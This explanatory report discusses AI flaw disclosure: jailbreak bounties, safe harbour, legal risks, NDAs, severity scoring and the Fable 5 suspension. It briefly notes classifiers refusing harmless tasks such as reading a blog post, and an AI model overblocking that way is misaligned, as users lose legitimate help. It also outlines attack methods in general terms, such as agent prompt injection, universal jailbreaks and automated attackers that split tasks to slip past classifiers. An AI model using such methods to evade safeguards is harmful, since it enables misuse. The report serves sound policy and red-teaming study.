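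SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, has a safety email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted screenshots of instructions for building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. The company may have acted on the report without telling him, but he had no way to know whether it was safe to publish anything.

Researchers outside the paid programmes have been able to report jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to Anthropic, through a public form for biological threats and an email address for the rest. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's complaint that these researchers have nowhere safe to report is therefore too strong in Anthropic's case. Their criticism does apply to what happens after a report, because neither route gives researchers clear permission to publish a jailbreak or share it with other developers,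 as the cyber programme does.

Gleave and Barton-Cooper also doubt that being well known solves the problem. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers before release and has contacts at others. They report that developers listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute their severity, choose their own timetable for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act. Gleave and Barton-Cooper sometimes had to contact people they knew inside a company to get a finding noticed, which most researchers cannot do.

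Anthropic's cyber channel is more open than its channels for biological threats, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute to government pressure. The timing supports them, since Anthropic opened the cyber programme soon after the government cut off Fable 5. But the difference could also exist because cybersecurity already has a large community used to coordinated disclosure, and because a leaked biological jailbreak could do harm that no later fix would undo. Still, neither reason seems to justify making biological reports less certain to get a reply.

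Google's and OpenAI's explanations for excluding jailbreaks partly answer these complaints. Both companies argue that such problems take long-term research rather than an ordinary bug fix. This could justify refusing to pay or to promise a repair date, but it does not justify failing to confirm that a report has arrived. Anthropic's security policy promises an acknowledgement within three business days, and jailbreak reports are no harder to acknowledge than other reports.

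Fear of liability may explain the silence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer might avoid documenting a model's risks because the record could later help someone prove negligence. They also note that in April 2026 OpenAI supported a bill limiting developers' liability for mass harm, though it later withdrew its support. That support shows that at least one developer cared about liability, but not that any developer ignored a jailbreak report because of it. Ignoring a report might not protect the developer, since the researcher still has a record of what she sent and when.

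### Breaking the rules to test them

Researchers who test a model's safeguards usually break their contract with the developer, because jailbreak tests are attempts to get harmful output, which usage policies forbid. The company's easiest response is to close the account, which it can do without going to court. This could end a project that depends on testing the same model repeatedly. Anthropic and OpenAI exempted the UK AI Security Institute's accounts from bans when it ran its automated attack, but independent researchers have no such arrangement.

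Whether the same test breaks criminal law is a separate question. The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding the access one has. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and companies can sue.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had searched a licence plate database in return for money. This broke his department's rules, but the Supreme Court decided that he had not exceeded his authorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because he was entitled to use the database. The Act covers people who obtain information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not people who use permitted access for a forbidden purpose.

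This decision helps someone who types a jailbreak into her own account on a public chatbot. She breaks the terms of service, but she uses a part of the system that the company has opened to her. The decision does not fully protect her, because the court did not decide whether a contract can limit access or only a technical barrier can.

Her position gets worse if the company bans her and she opens another account under a different name, since the company has withdrawn its permission. Testing a prompt injection on a stranger's email agent is riskier still, because if the agent sends her the stranger's private files, she has obtained information nobody allowed her to see. She can avoid this by creating two accounts and attacking one from the other. OpenAI's 2024 rules required researchers to use only their own accounts unless they had permission.

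In 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the Act for good-faith security research. The policy does not bind state prosecutors or prevent companies from suing. It covers research into a "security flaw or vulnerability", so the disagreement over whether a jailbreak is a security problem matters here as well as in the CVE Program. A researcher who finds a way to extract other customers' conversations clearly fits that description, but someone checking whether a hiring model treats women unfairly has much less reason to feel protected, even if her test is harmless.

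Copyright law may also restrict this testing. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to get around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, with exceptions that include some security research. A safeguard that stops a model from explaining how to make a weapon does not obviously control access to a copyrighted work, though one that stops it from reciting a memorised book comes closer. The security research exception is again a poor fit for tests of bias or false answers.

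Developers' policies do little to clarify whether testing is legal. Piao and colleagues found that only 36% of the disclosure policies that did not mention AI had a section on legal compliance. Three-quarters of those sections named no particular law and instead asked researchers to obey all applicable ones, which does not help a researcher who is unsure whether her test is legal.

Some evidence of a flaw is illegal to possess. The clearest example is child sexual abuse material, which some image and video models can produce. Longpre and colleagues warn that keeping or submitting such an image as evidence may be an offence, even if the image is synthetic and the person meant only to report the model. Researchers are normally advised to send a proof of concept, but in this case they could commit one crime by making the image and another by sending it to the developer.

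Few of the 12 reporting systems in the survey gave guidance on reports involving illegal material. Google directs these reports to its form for illegal content. FLARE-AI asks about such material at the start and refers people to the appropriate authorities instead of accepting the report. A developer cannot solve the problem by permitting the test, because the law forbids the material regardless.

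### Promises not to sue

The software industry responded to legal risk with safe harbour clauses, and AI developers have copied parts of that approach. Piao and colleagues found a safe harbour clause in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws, but in only 18% of the others. Based on those percentages, about 54 of the 264 companies, or one in five, had one. The companies that wrote AI rules also tended to have more complete policies, so the clauses may have little to do with AI.

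A clause may also fail to cover the research that most needs it. In its disclosure policy, Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who make a good-faith effort to find and report vulnerabilities "in accordance with this Policy". But the policy covers technical vulnerabilities in the company's computer systems and excludes adversarial testing of its models. Anthropic invites researchers to report jailbreaks by email, but a researcher who does so cannot be sure that the promise covers the testing that found the jailbreak.

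The conditions add to her uncertainty. Anthropic alone decides whether she acted in good faith. It presumes good faith only if she complies with all applicable laws, which is circular if she wants protection because she doesn't know how those laws apply. She must not live in a country under US government sanctions. In the February 2025 version, Anthropic also asks her to keep the flaw private until it gives written notice. It says it supports researchers' right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing, but it sets no date after which she may publish without its agreement.

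OpenAI's 2024 terms were clearer. They excluded jailbreaks from the bounty but expressly gave safe harbour to people researching "model issues" under the policy. A company can therefore decline to pay for jailbreaks and still protect the people who look for them. For ordinary vulnerabilities, OpenAI aimed to authorise publication within 90 days of receiving a report.

HackerOne, which runs disclosure programmes for other companies, records whether each programme has HackerOne's standard safe harbour and whether it has a separate one for AI. The record for Anthropic's closed unpaid programme showed the standard protection, but the AI entry was blank. In the May 2026 record for Anthropic's bounty, both entries were blank, although the policy contained the company's own promise not to sue. A blank entry may mean only that nobody filled it in, but a researcher can't show it to a lawyer as evidence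 of protection.

The best-known proposal for protecting outside researchers, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024), calls for two promises from developers. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would not sue people for good-faith safety research that followed its disclosure rules. The technical safe harbour would protect those researchers from losing their accounts. To keep abusers from claiming the same protection, a company could let universities or other trusted organisations vet applicants, or let suspended researchers appeal.

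The second promise matters because a company can stop a project without suing anyone, by closing the researcher's account. Anthropic's safe harbour wording covers legal action but does not mention account bans.

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, March 2025) was a further proposal, with 34 authors from machine learning, law, security and other fields. It included legal wording that developers could copy into their policies and a checklist for researchers. Longpre and Appel argued that without protection, many researchers never report what they find or tell only one of several affected companies. They did not count the missing reports, which would be difficult because people who are afraid to report a flaw may also be unwilling to discuss it in a survey.

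Adoption has been uneven. OpenAI's 2024 terms met part of the legal request, and Anthropic clearly invites researchers to study one subject through its cyber programme. But FLARE-AI, published by Longpre and colleagues in 2026, still described safe harbour as essential and researchers' liability as unresolved. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave similarly complained that companies often exclude jailbreaks from the security channels that safe harbour covers.

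### Could attackers hide behind a safe harbour?

Developers reasonably worry about making these promises more generous, because the person testing a jailbreak may really want the answer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram has trained members to use jailbreaks when planning attacks and designing explosives. To a developer, someone asking a chatbot about explosives to test its safeguards looks much like someone who wants to make explosives.

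The harm can also be harder to undo than in software. If Larch's researcher accidentally downloads a patient's letter, she can delete it and tell the company. But someone who jailbreaks a model and reads working instructions for a weapon will still know them after reporting the jailbreak.

Software rules deal with this by limiting what a researcher may do. Anthropic, for example, asks people not to exploit a vulnerability beyond the minimum needed to prove it. One file would be enough to prove Larch's bug. But a single harmful answer proves very little about a jailbreak, and showing that the jailbreak works reliably across many subjects may take dozens. The researcher has to choose between gathering evidence that might convince the developer and staying safely within the rules.

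Developers could help by publishing test questions that show whether a safeguard has failed without producing anything useful to an attacker. For example, if a classifier is meant to block a whole subject, researchers can test it with a harmless question from that subject. This would not work for every safeguard, since some failures are serious only when the answer is accurate and detailed, but honest researchers would collect fewer dangerous answers.

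A promise not to sue gives a real attacker very little. He is unlikely to report the jailbreak, and he loses the protection if he uses the answer to hurt someone. The company can still examine his conduct afterwards, and the government can still prosecute him. The threat of a lawsuit from an AI company is also unlikely to deter someone who is already planning a bombing. It mostly deters researchers who have jobs and savings and want to publish under their own names.

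Protecting researchers from account bans is more dangerous. Banning accounts is one of the few defences that work against someone who tries thousands of variations until one succeeds. If a company had to leave an account open whenever its owner claimed to be doing research, attackers would make the same claim. The vetting suggested in the 2024 proposal therefore seems necessary for research that involves many attempts.

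Developers already vet people in other settings. OpenAI vets security professionals who want fewer safeguards, and Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* gives accepted participants free access to its most advanced model for authorised testing, with the same classifiers as the public version. Anthropic also hopes to loosen some of Fable 5's restrictions on security work once it has better ways to identify legitimate users. The same checks could protect a researcher's account without requiring her to join a paid programme or sign a broad non-disclosure agreement.

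Vetting excludes people who need anonymity and favours those with a university or a well-known employer. Many useful reports come from people with neither. A developer could reduce this problem by reserving vetting for high-volume tests. It could promise not to sue someone who finds a jailbreak after a few attempts on an ordinary account, and offer her a quick appeal if an automatic system bans her. The daughter who reports the painkiller error should need neither the promise nor the appeal, since she only read an answer that the surgery's chatbot gave to her parent.

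## Do bug bounties work for AI systems?

AI developers now pay outsiders to report security holes in their products, jailbreaks and, very occasionally, evidence of wider harms such as bias. Bounties work best for security holes, because the company can confirm and repair them. Bounties also help find jailbreaks, but when a jailbreak contest ends without a winner, it is hard to tell whether the safeguard was strong or the contestants were inexperienced, badly equipped or poorly paid.

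Nobody has settled how well bounties work for ordinary software either. Walshe's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Supporting Data-driven Software Development Life-cycles with Bug Bounty Programmes*, points to many uncertainties about their efficacy despite their wide adoption. If Larch ran a bounty, it could count the bugs it had paid for, but it would not know how many of them its own engineers would have found anyway, or how many bugs were left.

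### Security holes

OpenAI started its bug bounty in 2023, offering up to $20,000 for a security hole in products such as ChatGPT. The Record's *ChatGPT's maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs* reported that by mid-June the company had accepted 50 vulnerabilities and paid an average of about $786 for each, or roughly $39,000 in total. At most one in 90 of the researchers who had signed up had earned anything. OpenAI raised its top reward to $100,000 in 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities*.

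Payments can fall far below the maximum, even for serious findings. In September 2026, three Indian researchers used Claude models to combine a flaw in image-processing software with one in OpenAI's sign-on system. They gained access to OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and the company's internal code, and proved this by having an employee's coding assistant propose a change to that code. *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems* (Kanchwala, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that they spent less than $3,000 on AI use and received $6,500. OpenAI fixed the sign-on flaw about 14 hours after their first report.

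The bounty worked very well as a way to get a vulnerability fixed, but the three skilled people behind the attack had only a few thousand dollars to share. One stage of their attack went through a community forum outside the bounty's scope, which may have reduced the award.

Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that OpenAI raised its rewards in early November. A critical vulnerability in a core product can earn a base reward of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000. Bonuses for well-made reports and for regular contributors can bring the total to $172,000. The $100,000 maximum base reward is unchanged from 2025, and most researchers will never get near it. They are more likely to notice the increases for medium, high and critical findings, where the midpoints of the reward ranges have more than quadrupled on average.

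OpenAI also promised to pay the difference on bounties it had awarded in the previous 30 days. The three researchers had announced their $6,500 by 18 September, so they probably missed the cut-off by about two weeks.

Bounty hunters may not be able to use every AI model in their work. Anthropic lists bug bounties among the activities that Claude Fable 5's classifiers should block for now, along with hacking and penetration testing.

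Google created a separate reward programme for AI products in October 2025, offering up to $20,000 for the most serious flaws in its main products, or $30,000 with bonuses. The best-paid category was for "rogue actions", in which an attacker makes an AI system change someone's account or data, for instance by planting text that leads an assistant to unlock the person's front door. Google excluded jailbreaks from the programme, as it does from its unpaid one.

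### Hijacked agents

A hijacked agent can leak files or spend money, so the damage resembles an ordinary security breach even though the attack targets the model. OpenAI pays for reports of such attacks through the safety bounty it opened in March 2026. The programme also covers agents that take prohibited actions on OpenAI's website at scale, leaks of proprietary information about how its models reason, and ways to evade account bans. Quinn reports a top reward of $7,500, less than a tenth of the security bounty's top reward at the time.

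To qualify for OpenAI's bug bounty, an attack that hijacks someone's agent must work at least 50% of the time. This makes reports easier to check, because an attack that works half the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. But the threshold is a poor guide to danger. A hidden instruction that works 20% of the time would not qualify, yet an attacker who emailed it to 1,000 people with vulnerable agents could expect to rob about 200 of them. OpenAI could ask for more attempts instead of a higher success rate and get reports that are just as easy to confirm.

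The largest contest of this kind was the Agent Red-Teaming Challenge, which the security company Gray Swan ran in the spring of 2025. Participants competed for a share of $171,800 by attacking 22 models in 44 invented workplaces, trying to get agents to leak private data, make forbidden payments or break other rules. More than 60,000 of about 1.8 million attempts succeeded. Rowe notes in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that the UK AI Security Institute collaborated on the challenge and helped judge it.

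A little over 3% of attacks in the contest succeeded, but an attacker can keep trying, and every model failed at least once. Though many of the 60,000 successes probably repeated one another, the contest gave many models the same tasks and produced enough successes to compare them. A bounty that stops at the first valid report would have recorded only one success, which is too few for a comparison.

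### Jailbreaks

OpenAI originally argued that paying for jailbreaks made no sense. It explained in 2023 that safety issues in models "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. Its safety bounty still follows this reasoning. It excludes jailbreaks but may reward other flaws if they lead directly to harm and have a clear remedy.

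OpenAI has made an exception for biology. In 2025 it ran private campaigns for ChatGPT Agent and then GPT-5, each offering $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten dangerous questions in a set. A team that needed several jailbreaks to do this could win $10,000. OpenAI later ran another campaign for GPT-5.5. Researchers must apply, be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic sets similar conditions for its programme on biological and other weapons.

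The exception seems inconsistent with OpenAI's original argument, because a jailbreak about biology is no more discrete than any other jailbreak. A better explanation is that biological misuse could do so much harm that OpenAI will pay for reports it cannot fully act on. Blocking a family of jailbreaks for a few months is worth $25,000 if one of them might have helped someone make a weapon.

There is also a case for paying researchers well. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has written that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market. That is plausible, although someone willing to sell strangers help with weapons may not apply to a bounty program. Good pay probably has more influence on whether honest people spend their free time looking for flaws.

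OpenAI's biology campaigns run for limited periods, so someone who finds a biological jailbreak after the deadline may have no way to be paid for reporting it until the next campaign. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that such bounties often last only a month or two and cover a single product or type of attack. They want programmes to run all year, as ordinary software bounties usually do. Anthropic has an open channel for reporting jailbreaks of Fable 5 that could help with cyberattacks, but it doesn't pay for the reports.

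### Bias and other wider harms

In the summer of 2021, Twitter held the first well-known bias bounty, on the program that chose which part of a photograph to show in a preview. Anyone could download the code, look for unfair behaviour and submit evidence with an explanation of who was harmed. The first prize was $3,500.

Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student, won it by generating artificial faces and altering them step by step until the program rated them as more worth showing. The changes tended to make the faces slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned. Other winners found that the program was likely to crop out people with white hair, and that it favoured Latin script over Arabic.

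These findings were useful, but Twitter had already begun to retire the program they described. The contest was therefore a poor test of whether a bounty gets bias fixed, though it showed that outsiders can produce good evidence of bias for modest prizes. After Elon Musk bought the company in 2022, he dismissed most of the team that had organised the contest.

HackerOne's *Response to UK Secure AI Infrastructure Call for Information* (2026) still cites Twitter's account of the contest, and calls incentive-based testing essential to making AI secure and trustworthy. HackerOne runs bug bounties as a business, so it has a commercial interest in that view. The DEF CON trial supports a narrower claim, that participants can learn to build a statistical case for a flaw if the judges give them a lot of help.

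That help is expensive, which may be why bias bounties have remained occasional events. Larch can check a report about its server in an afternoon, but a company that receives a claim of bias has to examine the sample, decide whether the difference is unfair, and perhaps consult people who know the group concerned. The company would spend much more on judging claims than on prizes. A bounty would also be a bad fit for the surgery's painkiller error, because patients will come across such errors without being paid to look. The surgery needs a place for patients to send reports far more than it needs a prize fund.

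### When nobody wins

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers meant to block help with cyberattacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes how the company tested the model, reports that a public bounty run with Gray Swan drew about 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours of effort, and that none produced a universal jailbreak.

The people who put in those hours were attacking Claude Opus 4.8, not Fable 5. Opus 4.8 is a less capable model that Anthropic had fitted with the same classifier as Fable 5 and a similar probe (a small program that looks for signs of misuse in the model's internal calculations). SC Media's *'Mythos-level' Fable model released to public* repeated the figures without mentioning the substitution. A separate private contest used Fable 5, and none of its 2,000 submissions was a successful jailbreak.

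Several other groups tested the same or similar safeguards:

| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, two that worked on single tasks |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| UK AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single harmful questions, then some multi-step attacks |
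| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier attack | An exploit for the Firefox browser, but no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | No help with ransomware |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per attempt | 5% of short tasks completed |

AISI got further in a few hours than the public contestants did in 1,000 hours, partly because they had different goals. The bounty required contestants to get the model to complete whole tasks, such as exploiting a vulnerability or writing ransomware. They could use other AI models as helpers, but the tested model had to do the essential reasoning. A jailbreak counted as universal only if it worked on most or all of the cyber tasks. AISI's first jailbreak got the model to answer single questions on subjects such as finding and exploiting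 vulnerabilities, but it did not reliably produce long attacks.

Anthropic's standard is defensible, because an agent that carries out an attack is more dangerous than a chatbot that explains one step of it. The company also chose tasks that its earlier models could usually complete, so that a failure would reflect the safeguards and not a lack of ability. But if the prize had been for a jailbreak like AISI's, the same contest might well have had a winner. AISI warns that its results were interim and that the time it took does not measure how Fable 5 compares with other models.

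The 1,000 hours are also a poor measure of how much expert effort went into the contest. Suppose an expert needs 40 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak, and that experts contributed 20 of the 1,000 hours while everyone else had no realistic chance. The expected number of successes would be 0.5, and if discoveries are treated as random events, the contest would end without a winner about 61% of the time (e^−0.5). Nobody outside Anthropic and Gray Swan can say how close this is to the truth. However, the average attempt in the public contest took only 36 seconds, which suggests there were many quick tries alongside any patient work.

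Contestants also lacked tools that a determined attacker would want. They had no API access to Fable 5 or Opus 4.8, so they could not automate attacks at scale, and they could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after the classifier blocked them. Anthropic mentions both limits and adds that its checks on participants and the private contest's short duration limited the number of attempts on Fable 5.

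Anthropic's earlier classifiers withstood thousands of hours of manual attacks before AISI's automated attack got through them. The earlier testing had measured resistance only to manual attacks. Trajectory Labs spent about five days trying to use AISI's method against the new safeguards and found no universal jailbreak, though it did get some answers to single questions. That result is more informative than another few hundred hours of manual attempts would be, because AISI's method had already defeated the earlier classifiers.

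The size of the prize also matters. Suppose a researcher thinks 40 hours of work would give her a 2% chance of winning $25,000, the prize OpenAI offered in its biology bounty. Her expected reward is $500, or $12.50 an hour, and less if someone else might claim the prize first. A skilled tester can earn more than that elsewhere. The stronger a safeguard seems, the less reason testers have to enter, so a contest may lose its best people when their failure to break the safeguard would be most informative.

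Something like this seems to have happened in the private contest. Anthropic decided to continue it as work paid by the hour, because it was difficult and to keep participants engaged. Hourly pay is better for learning how strong a safeguard is, because it buys a known amount of effort from known people, whether or not they succeed. A bounty is cheaper if the aim is only to collect any jailbreaks that strangers find.

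Some of the best evidence in the system card comes from Anthropic's automated attacker, which could backtrack when blocked and split a task into harmless-looking parts. It completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7 and 57% with Opus 4.8, under those models' normal safeguards, but only 5% with Fable 5. Because the attacker and tasks were the same, the drop must be due largely to the new safeguards. Bounties could likewise include a weaker model as a second target. If contestants broke the weaker model within an hour but failed to break the stronger one, readers would know that the contestants were competent.

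Even a well-designed contest doesn't show how often a classifier blocks harmless requests, which users also need to know. No contestant could get past a classifier that blocked every message. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM, complained that Fable 5 refused "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post", according to SC Media. Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards were stricter than it would like. A company that publishes a bounty result should include the false alarm rate for the same version.

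Anthropic made a fairly modest claim for its safeguards. It expected them to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and promised to act quickly if a universal jailbreak became public. The tests are consistent with that claim. They suggest that a casual user is unlikely to turn Fable 5 into a reliable hacking assistant, but they are much weaker evidence that a well-funded team with a month to work would fail.

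The argument about what counts as a successful jailbreak continued after the launch. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic examined a researcher's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5 and rejected it, concluding that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained general information that was already public. Anthropic may well have been right, but the developer was again judging whether its own model had been jailbroken.

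### The British principles

AISI's *From bugs to bypasses*, published with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in September 2025, considers how far ordinary vulnerability disclosure can help with AI safeguards. It uses "safeguard bypass" to mean a jailbreak or anything else that defeats a model's protections, and its advice covers both bounties and unpaid disclosure programmes.

Their first piece of advice is to get ordinary security in order. As Rowe reports it, a developer without mature processes for security and disclosure may mishandle the bypasses that people send in. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* lists three further principles:

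- Define the scope clearly, so that participants know what success looks like.
- Carry out an internal review and deal with the weaknesses it finds before inviting outsiders.
- Make reports easy to track and reproduce, for instance with unique identifiers and tools for copying and sharing a conversation.

This is familiar to anyone who has run a software bounty, and the DEF CON trial showed why it matters. The organisers had connected the safety filter permissively, which an internal review might have caught before anyone arrived.

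The agencies expected these programmes to encourage responsible disclosure and give researchers practice, but warned that sorting reports could be costly and that having a programme does not make a model safer. They left several of the hardest questions open, including what incentives participants need, how to handle attacks that work on several companies' models, and how public a programme should be. Developers and researchers have since clashed openly over how public programmes should be.

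### Non-disclosure agreements

Researchers who join OpenAI's or Anthropic's private programme for weapons-related jailbreaks must agree to keep more than the jailbreak confidential, according to terms quoted by Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Anthropic forbids participants to disclose "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones) outside of the Program without express consent". OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement covers all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications", where completions are the text a model produces in response to prompts.

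Developers have a serious reason for secrecy. A successful entry in a biology bounty includes both a working method for getting dangerous answers and some of the answers themselves. Those answers remain dangerous after the developer blocks the method, so a promise to wait 90 days before publishing would not be enough.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that risk but think the agreements restrict much more than it justifies, and in practice protect the companies' reputations more than the public. A rule that covers resolved jailbreaks has no end date. A rule that covers all findings could stop a participant from saying even that she broke a model, or that the company took four months to respond. Because both programmes forbid outside disclosure without consent, she may also be unable to warn a government or another developer whose model has the same weakness.

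A company can share the findings it receives, so a confidentiality agreement does not necessarily keep them from everyone who needs them. But the company decides whether to share a finding, and the participant may never learn whether it did. The law is also unclear when a jailbreak works on models from two companies. A participant who finds it on one company's model and reports it under that company's agreement may not know whether telling the other company would breach the agreement.

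Secrecy also makes a contest's results harder to trust. A developer can announce that its safeguard survived a biology bounty, while participants may not be free to say that the rules were unusually strict or that the judges rejected a good submission. The developer already chooses the contestants, the questions and the winners. If it also controls what everyone may report afterwards, outsiders lose the easiest way to check those choices.

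Some researchers stay away as a result. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe largely critical reactions on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 biology bounty. Users complained that participants would have no recourse if OpenAI rejected their work. One interested user wrote that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask". A few comments cannot show how many capable people a bounty loses, but they fit an objection from Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty. She asks why anyone would sign such an agreement to tell a company what is wrong with it, especially when payment is uncertain.

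If strict terms drive a skilled jailbreaker out of a programme, the developer loses both the report and any influence over what happens to it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that many jailbreakers already publish their methods on X, and they fear that people who feel badly treated will do the same to get attention or force a fix. They cite an independent researcher who publicly released six Microsoft vulnerabilities.

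Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose narrower confidentiality agreements. Participants would still have to keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret. Once the developer had fixed the jailbreak, or a reasonable period had passed, participants could describe their work in general terms. They could also inform government bodies, and tell other developers about jailbreaks that affect several families of models.

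This proposal seems a much better trade-off because it withholds nearly everything an attacker could use directly, much as AISI did when it published its automated attack. It still has a weakness: even a general description can save an expert from having to try other kinds of attack.

For biology, a developer could reasonably ask to review the description of a jailbreak before publication and remove details that would help an attacker. The agreement would need to limit the review to those details and set a deadline for it, or the developer could again block publication. The developer would have no reason to remove the date of the report, the date of the fix or the fact that the jailbreak worked.

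## How is the severity of a jailbreak judged?

Suppose the researcher who found the jailbreak for cyberattacks has reported it. Its severity affects how fast the developer should fix it, how much the developer should pay her and whether a government needs to know. For a software bug, the usual starting point is a CVSS score. No scale for jailbreaks is as widely accepted, and in June 2026 a dispute over the severity of one jailbreak took a leading AI model offline for 19 days.

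Developers need a way to rank jailbreaks because they cannot eliminate them all. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, published in the newsletter Resilient Cyber, reports that NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev proved in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt.

### Trying to score one with CVSS

Scoring a bug with version 3.1 of CVSS involves answering eight questions. Larch's bug is easy to score, but for the researcher's jailbreak, the second question is already hard to answer.

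| CVSS question | Larch's bug | The jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Where can the attacker be? | Anywhere on the network | Anywhere on the network |
| Can the attacker expect repeatable success? | Yes | Not on one attempt, if it works 20% of the time |
| What privileges does the attacker need? | None | An account that anyone can open |
| Must another person do something? | No | No |
| Does the damage reach systems beyond the flawed one? | No | Only if the networks that users attack count |
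| How much confidentiality is lost? | A lot | None for the developer, perhaps a lot for the networks |
| How much integrity is lost? | None | Perhaps a little, since the model broke its rules |
| How much availability is lost? | None | None for the developer, perhaps a lot for the networks |

Larch's answers produce the score of 7.5. For the jailbreak, suppose the scorer decides that an attacker can keep trying and that needing a free account is no obstacle. If she counts only harm to the chatbot and finds none, the formula gives 0. If she treats the broken refusal as a small loss of integrity, it gives 5.3. If she assumes that users will wreck other people's networks, it gives 10. The last answer stretches the rules, because CVSS is meant for the direct results of exploiting a bug, but it is the only one that reflects why people worry about this jailbreak. Version 4.0 has separate ratings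 for harm to the flawed system and harm to other systems, so the scorer still has to make the same choice.

The middle score, 5.3, has a different problem. It would be the same for a jailbreak that gets a chatbot to swear and one that gets it to write ransomware, because both break the model's rules. The eight questions don't cover what the model's answers let someone do, or whether that person could have done it without the model.

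CVSS also has critics within software security. Resilient Cyber objects that its scores don't reflect whether attackers are using a bug or can reach the affected machine. CISA has stopped using CVSS to set repair deadlines for US federal agencies and moved to a decision method called SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization). Another system, EPSS, estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a numbered bug in the next 30 days. SSVC and EPSS can supplement a CVSS score for Larch's bug, but judging a jailbreak requires different questions.

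### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations doing defensive security work under Project Glasswing.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Amazon engineers gave their report to the US Commerce Department on 12 June, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic launches new safety classifier to block jailbreak technique Amazon flagged* (2026). *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, adds that officials had heard of successful jailbreaks by several other companies.

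The same day, the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals inside and outside the United States from both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for all users. CNAS describes the order as the first use of export controls to restrict an AI model and attributes it to Anthropic's failure to fix the jailbreak and disable access immediately.

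Anthropic thought the government had overreacted. It told officials that the jailbreak was fairly simple, that other models could achieve the same thing and that it revealed no flaw in Fable 5's safety systems, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). In public it described "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" for which it had received only verbal evidence. The administration answered that the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote that he hoped Anthropic would fix the problem so Fable 5 could return, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*.

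Anthropic showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, the bug bounty specialist who objects to non-disclosure agreements. She told Axios that the researchers had found vulnerabilities by asking questions that ordinary defenders would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. Anthropic chose her as a reader, but she has often criticised how technology companies handle vulnerabilities, so her opinion carries some weight.

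Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and with Amazon. It found that many less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work.

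Fable 5's safeguards had been blocking such work because Anthropic built a margin for error into the classifiers. The company sorts jailbreaks by whether they get beyond that margin, and how far. A minor jailbreak reaches only requests that are probably harmless, a narrow harmful one unlocks a particular dangerous behaviour, and a universal one is the most serious. Anthropic classed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June as minor.

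This helps explain why the two sides disagreed so sharply about the same report. Officials saw a real failure, because Fable 5 had done something its safeguards were supposed to prevent. Anthropic considered how much the failure helped an attacker and concluded that it hardly helped at all. The tests on other models support Anthropic's conclusion, but the government did not have those results when it issued the order.

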